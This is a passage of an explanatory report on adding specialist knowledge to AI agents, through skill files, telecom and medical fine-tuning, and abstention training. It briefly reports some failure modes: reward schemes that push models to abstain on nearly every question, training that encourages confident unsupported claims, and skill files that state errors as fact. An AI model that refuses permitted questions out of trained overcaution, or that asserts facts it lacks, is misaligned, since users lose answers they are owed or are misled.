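| Office work | 12.6 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 14 |
| Software engineering | 11.6 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 16 |
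| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 8 |

Li and colleagues think that skills help most where a model's training included few examples of the procedure. That would explain the small gains in software and mathematics. But even without skills, the agents did better in natural science than in software engineering, so they must already have had some ability in natural science.

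One of the natural science successes may be a case of unused knowledge. Agents had to use American river data to identify places at risk of flooding. Without the skill, they tried simple thresholds or unsuitable statistics and succeeded 1.9% of the time. The skill named the US Geological Survey's method, the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, and explained how to calculate it. Success rose to 68.5%. The method is in hydrology textbooks, so many of the models could probably have described it if asked, but they needed to be told to use it for this task.

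Skills lowered scores on 13 of the 87 tasks, by at most 7.4 points. Some skills led the agent to use a complicated method when a simple one would have worked. Tasks with four or more skills gained 10.1 points, compared with 19.0 for those with two or three. The five tasks with the longest instructions gained only 0.7 points. Each group contains different tasks, so length may not be the cause, but the results don't support the idea that a company should write down everything it knows.

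The average gain of 16.6 points is probably higher than a company should expect, because reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. They also chose good skills, which averaged 10.1 out of 12 for quality, compared with 6.2 for publicly shared skills. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a plan for a new test, adds that most studies give the agent skills picked for the task, while in practice an agent has to choose from whatever its owner has installed.

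SkillsBench doesn't isolate the effect of structure either, because Li and colleagues didn't test agents with the same information written as ordinary documentation, or with irrelevant text of the same length. They list both tests as future work. In the flood task, a single sentence naming the distribution might have produced much of the gain. Scores from different papers that use SkillsBench aren't directly comparable, because its tasks have changed between versions (*Evolve Where It Matters*, 2026).

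Li and colleagues also had three models write their own skills before a fresh session attempted each task:

| Model | No skills | Its own skills | Expert skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three models did worse with skills they had written themselves than with none. In a small sample of runs that Li and colleagues read, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had ignored their skills in ten of 12 runs. An unopened skill file shouldn't lower a score, so much of the drop remains unexplained. In at least one run, Claude put so much effort into writing the skill that it had too little left for the task.

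Some of the skills that agents did open presented errors as fact. One gave a 3D scan's units as millimetres and included an instruction to convert them, which made the calculated mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand. This example is disputable, because the benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well.

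## Training models for a specialism

A company can also build a field's knowledge into a general model by training it further on that field's texts, examples or tasks. This specialised training lets an agent recall what it would otherwise have to look up.

### Texts, worked examples and checkable tasks

Developers usually start by training the model on the field's texts, such as standards, manuals or journal articles. The model learns to predict each next word, as it did in its original training. For the property company, the texts might include BS 7671 and guides for electricians. This stage mainly adds facts and vocabulary. It can also weaken general skills such as following instructions, because training only on wiring rules doesn't reinforce them.

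Developers next train the model on worked examples, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Each example pairs a request with a good response, such as a surveyor's note with the correct work order. The model learns to imitate the responses, so it picks up habits such as what to check first, which format to use and how confident to sound. But if the responses contain facts that the model doesn't know, it also gets practice at making confident statements without any basis for them.

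The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each task several times, the program scores every attempt, and training makes the better attempts more likely. In a common version called GRPO, the size of the push depends on how an attempt's score, $R_i$, compares with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

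If one attempt out of four is right and scores 1, training pushes the model towards it with a weight of about +1.7 and away from each of the three wrong ones with a weight of about −0.6. If all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from the task. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a procedure reliable if the model sometimes gets it right, but it can't supply a fact that none of the attempts contains. It can also damage calibration. When only right answers score, a wrong guess scores the same as abstaining, and *TruthRL* (2025) reports that such a reward soon drove abstention almost to zero.

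### A model for telecom engineers

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues released TelecomGPT-R1, a family of open models for telecom engineering. They started from the 4, 9 and 27 billion parameter versions of Qwen3.5, a general model. They skipped the first stage and trained the models on worked examples, then with reinforcement learning.

Their 104,880 training items come from public sources and cover four kinds of work:

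- deciding which 3GPP working group is responsible for a function or procedure
- answering questions about telecom facts and terms
- doing calculations and reading program code and tables
- working out which of eight faults slowed down a mobile connection, using measurements from a test drive

Of these items, 92,380 are worked examples with written-out reasoning and 12,500 are tasks for reinforcement learning.

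Larger general models wrote the reasoning. On the working-group questions, models such as GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced an acceptable explanation for only about half, even though they were given the right answer. They lacked facts such as which group owns which document. Wang and colleagues identified the fact missing from each failed explanation, supplied it and asked again. The models then produced an acceptable explanation for every question.

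The worked examples had to come before reinforcement learning because the untrained model sometimes failed every attempt at a task. For example, it always assigned one question containing the words "authenticate" and "authorize" to SA3, the security group, although other terms in the question pointed to SA2. Every attempt scored zero, so reinforcement learning had no successful attempts to reinforce.

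For factual questions and calculations, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Working-group questions also allow partial credit. The model gains 0.10 if it considers the right group and 0.15 if its final choice belongs to the right family of groups, but loses 0.30 if it finds the right group and then rejects it. A model that rejects the right group for another in the same family therefore scores 0.10 + 0.15 − 0.30 = −0.05.

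On fault-diagnosis questions, a correct diagnosis earns 0.5 even if the model picks the wrong answer letter, provided all the supporting calculations are right. The 9-billion-parameter version reached 58.0% on these questions when only the final answer counted, 65.2% when it also got credit for unchecked reasoning, and 87.5% when a program checked the calculations.

The table shows results for the largest version on seven telecom tests:

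| Test | Qwen3.5-27B | After worked examples | After reinforcement learning | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working groups (3GPP-TSG) | 45.3% | 72.0% | 84.2% | 70.0% |
| Open radio networks (ORANBench) | 76.4% | 89.3% | 91.4% | 86.0% |
| Program code (srsRANBench) | 79.2% | 84.7% | 91.3% | 84.7% |
| Fault diagnosis (TeleLogs) | 52.4% | 64.8% | 99.0% | 82.0% |
| Calculations (TeleMath) | 29.8% | 77.4% | 82.4% | 73.0% |
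| Telecom knowledge (TeleQnA) | 81.3% | 85.4% | 91.2% | 85.2% |
| Standards tables (TeleTables) | 84.9% | 90.0% | 88.0% | 48.0% |
| Mean of all seven | 64.2% | 80.5% | 89.6% | 75.6% |
| Mean without TeleTables | 60.7% | 78.9% | 89.9% | 80.2% |

Wang and colleagues report that TelecomGPT-R1 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 14 points, Claude Opus 4.6 by 16 and GPT-5 by 18. This overstates its advantage because TelecomGPT-R1 was tested on an easier version of TeleTables. Even Qwen3.5-27B, without specialist training, scored 84.9% on that version, far above every leading general model. Without TeleTables, the lead over Gemini is about 10 points. On the other six tests, a specialised AT&T model with only 8.3 billion parameters matches TelecomGPT-R1, averaging 90.0%. The comparison also leaves out the strongest general models of late 2026.

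The gain over Qwen3.5-27B is larger, at 25 points, but it doesn't all come from new knowledge. Training on just 1% of the data (924 worked examples and 125 tasks) raised the 9-billion-parameter version's score from 53.7% to 62.2%, more than a quarter of its full gain. That few examples can't teach much about telecom, so the model probably learned how to approach and present its answers. It also benefited from learning procedures. On TeleMath, it scored 44.0% after training on answers alone and 72.0% after training on answers with suitable reasoning.

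Reinforcement learning slightly lowered the TeleTables scores of all three versions. Training on one kind of task mostly helped with that kind and sometimes made the model worse at others, but training on a mix of all four kinds largely prevented this decline. Wang and colleagues don't report tests of general skills, calibration or abstention, so all three may have declined. They removed only exact copies of the test questions from the training data, so close variants may have remained.

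### Medical models that didn't beat their originals

Specialist training may not help in other fields as it did in telecom. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) compared ten medical language models, each with the general model it was built from. The two models in each pair had the same size and design, so only the medical training differed.

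Small changes in a prompt can favour one model over another, so Jeong and colleagues searched for the best prompt for each model separately, trying up to 110 combinations of layout and sample questions. To screen out differences likely to be due to chance, they redrew the test questions at random 10,000 times and counted a difference only if its 95% interval excluded zero.

The table shows how often the medical model did better or worse than its original, across all pairs and sets of questions:

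| Questions | Medical model better | No clear difference | Medical model worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, no sample questions | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge, three samples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes, no samples | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes, three samples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Medical knowledge, after training on similar questions | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
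| Clinical notes, after training on similar questions | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

The last two rows show the most favourable case for medical training, in which both models in a pair also trained on practice questions for the test. The medical models then scored only 1.6 percentage points higher on medical knowledge, on average. They did almost no better on clinical notes, which are closer to a hospital's real work.

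Careless comparisons would have hidden this result. When Jeong and colleagues chose the prompt to suit only the medical model and did not account for chance, the medical models won 74.2% of the comparisons in the first row instead of 9.0%.

Some of the losses came from badly formatted answers. When the software forced the models to choose one of the answer letters, the share of losses in the first row fell from 34.8% to 14.6%, while wins rose only to 16.9%. One of the ten models, BioMistral-7B, beat the original model it was trained from on several sets of medical knowledge questions and lost on none.

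Jeong and colleagues suggest that the general models may already have been trained on much of the same medical text. Medical journals are abundant online, whereas general models recall telecom tables badly. Keng and Sun's more recent comparison of Llama with its medical version fits this pattern. The difference between medicine and telecom may also come from the kind of training. Most of the medical models were trained largely on articles or on questions and answers, while TelecomGPT-R1 was also trained on tasks where a program checked its output. But Wang and colleagues didn't search for the best prompt for each model, so a better prompt for Qwen3.5 might have reduced the gain they reported.

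### New facts can damage old ones

Teaching a model new facts through worked examples can make it less reliable on facts it already knew. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using Google's PaLM 2-S model and short questions such as "Where is Benedict located?"

The researchers asked the model each question in ten different prompts and collected 170 answers per question. If none was right, they classed the fact as unknown. They then trained copies of the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the copies on questions that weren't in the training data.

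The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about known ones. As it learned them, its accuracy on the test fell in roughly a straight line:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3k - 8.3u$$

Here $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and $u$ is the same share for unknown facts. If half the set is unknown, a model scores about 41% when it has learned only the known half and about 36% once it has learned both. Gekhman and colleagues trained a model only on unknown facts until it had learned them all. It then answered 56% of the questions that the original model had consistently got right.

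Stopping training early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the damage. Neither is much help to a company that wants to teach the model new facts, because early stopping works mainly by ending training before the model learns them.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) confirmed the effect on three small open models and found a way to limit it. In their main experiment, training on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts lowered accuracy on other known facts by about 15 points from its peak. Training only on known facts did not cause this drop.

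One remedy is self-distillation. Researchers save a copy of the model after a short first round of training, then penalise the model whenever its predictions drift too far from the copy's. This reduced the loss from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a simpler remedy, which is to add a small number of known facts late in training.

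To find out why models forget old facts when they learn new ones, Kaplan and colleagues taught a model that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece. The model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the invented places had random codes for names, it forgot almost nothing, even after learning a million facts. New facts therefore seem to interfere with old ones that resemble them. Successive editions of a standard are very similar, so they may be especially prone to this interference, but the experiments didn't include standards.

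Interference explains why a model forgets, but not why it makes things up about subjects it never knew. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) studied the second problem in *Stick to What You Know*, using ordinary worked examples written by volunteers. The researchers split each response into separate claims, tested whether the model could recall each one before being trained on the examples, and removed those it couldn't. They then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on the original examples and another on the edited ones.

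Removing unfamiliar facts from the training examples made the model more likely to acknowledge its limits, but less informative. When asked for biographies of 500 people, the copy trained with the unfamiliar facts refused four times, and Wikipedia supported 36.0% of its claims. The copy trained without them refused 252 times, and Wikipedia supported 56.2% of its claims, but it gave 2,561 true claims in total, compared with 5,061 from the other copy. Becker and colleagues recommend retrieval or continued training on texts for adding new facts.

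### Teaching a model to abstain

Developers can also train a model to notice what it doesn't know. The simplest way is to give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, but this easily makes a model abstain too much. Early in training, many groups of attempts contain only wrong answers and abstentions. In those groups, abstaining always scores best, so the model may learn to abstain before it has learned to answer.

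Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, make the reward depend on what the model can do. If at least one attempt at a question is right, right answers score 1, while wrong answers and abstentions both score −1. If no attempt is right, abstaining scores 1 and a wrong answer −1. Training begins with a stage that mostly rewards right answers, so that the model first finds out what it can recall. ("Finds out" here means only that more of its attempts succeed.)

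They trained Llama-3.1-8B on general questions and then tested it on biomedical ones:

| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt that allows abstaining | 55.8% | 0.3% | 43.9% |
| Reward for right answers only | 66.0% | 0% | 34.0% |
| Fixed scores of 1, 0 and −1 | 39.0% | 57.0% | 4.0% |
| KARL | 57.7% | 32.8% | 9.5% |

KARL cut wrong answers by more than three-quarters without reducing right ones. It probably withheld some answers unnecessarily, since the version trained only for right answers got 66.0% right, about 8 points more than KARL. That gap is a rough estimate of how many answers KARL withheld unnecessarily. For the fixed scores, the gap is 27 points.

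The method trains on answerable questions that the model gets wrong, the kind of gap that matters most in specialist work. But the results come from short factual questions, and an agent also has to decide whether to keep searching.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained an agent that searches Wikipedia. They measured $p$, how often the agent answered each training question correctly, and set the basic reward for abstaining at $1 - p^{0.2}$. Abstaining earns 0.13 on a question the agent gets right half the time, so answering is better, but 0.45 on one it gets right 5% of the time. The reward for abstaining is reduced if the agent starts to abstain too often overall.

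Training the agent with a reward for abstaining cut wrong answers from 43.6% to 27.9%, compared with training the same agent without one. Right answers fell from 55.2% to 52.9%, and abstentions rose from 1.2% to 19.2%. On balance, about seven in eight of the extra abstentions replaced wrong answers, and the rest replaced right ones. When the agent had no worked examples to start from, a fixed reward of just 0.05 for abstaining led it to abstain on 99.9% of questions.

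An abstention is more useful if it identifies what is missing. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) gives a model 0.3 points for abstaining on an unanswerable question and the full point only if it also names the missing information. The model loses a point for abstaining on an answerable question. An agent that did not know the rooftop unit's weight would earn most of its reward by asking for it.

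### Training or looking it up

In TeleTables, Ezzakri and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B with and without telecom training, and in each case with and without the right table. The training helped this small model more than the table did.

But the training data included some of the tables used in the test, though not the test questions, and a stronger general model did far better than the trained one when given the table. Training on ordinary tables with no telecom content could also help more than telecom training. With the telecom table supplied, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on such ordinary tables through reinforcement learning scored 73.0%, compared with 65.0% for the telecom-trained version. Another version, trained on worked examples about business tables, scored 46.4%, slightly below the untrained model.

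The two approaches also differ in practical ways:

| | Specialised training | Supplied knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Updating | The company has to train again, and the model may still recall the old rule | Someone replaces a document |
| Cost | High at the start, but a small trained model can be cheap to run | Lower at the start, but the agent has to search and read for every task |
| Traceable sources | The model can't show where it learned a fact | The agent can show the passage, although it may misread it |
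| Private data | Facts from private files may come out in answers to any user | Software can limit which files each user's agent may open |

Privacy can also favour a specialised model. Kumar and colleagues point out that users of a closed model have to share their prompts and data with its owner and can't adjust its parameters. A telecom company could instead run TelecomGPT-R1 on its own computers. Even the 4-billion-parameter version averaged 79.8% on the seven tests, compared with 64.2% for the untrained 27-billion-parameter model. The case for a specialised model is therefore strongest when a company has a narrow job that it repeats thousands of times, a reliable way to check the answers, and data that it can't share with outsiders.

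General models have the advantage when the work is varied, the rules change often or public text covers the field well. They also improve quickly. Jeong and colleagues note that the general Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters outscored Meditron, an earlier medical model with 70 billion, on a public ranking of medical tests. A company that trains its own model may have to repeat the training on each new general model to keep its lead.

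A company can also use both training and the document. In the repair case, it could train its agent to check which edition of BS 7671 is in force before ordering parts, and keep the 32-amp limit in the document, where someone can change it.
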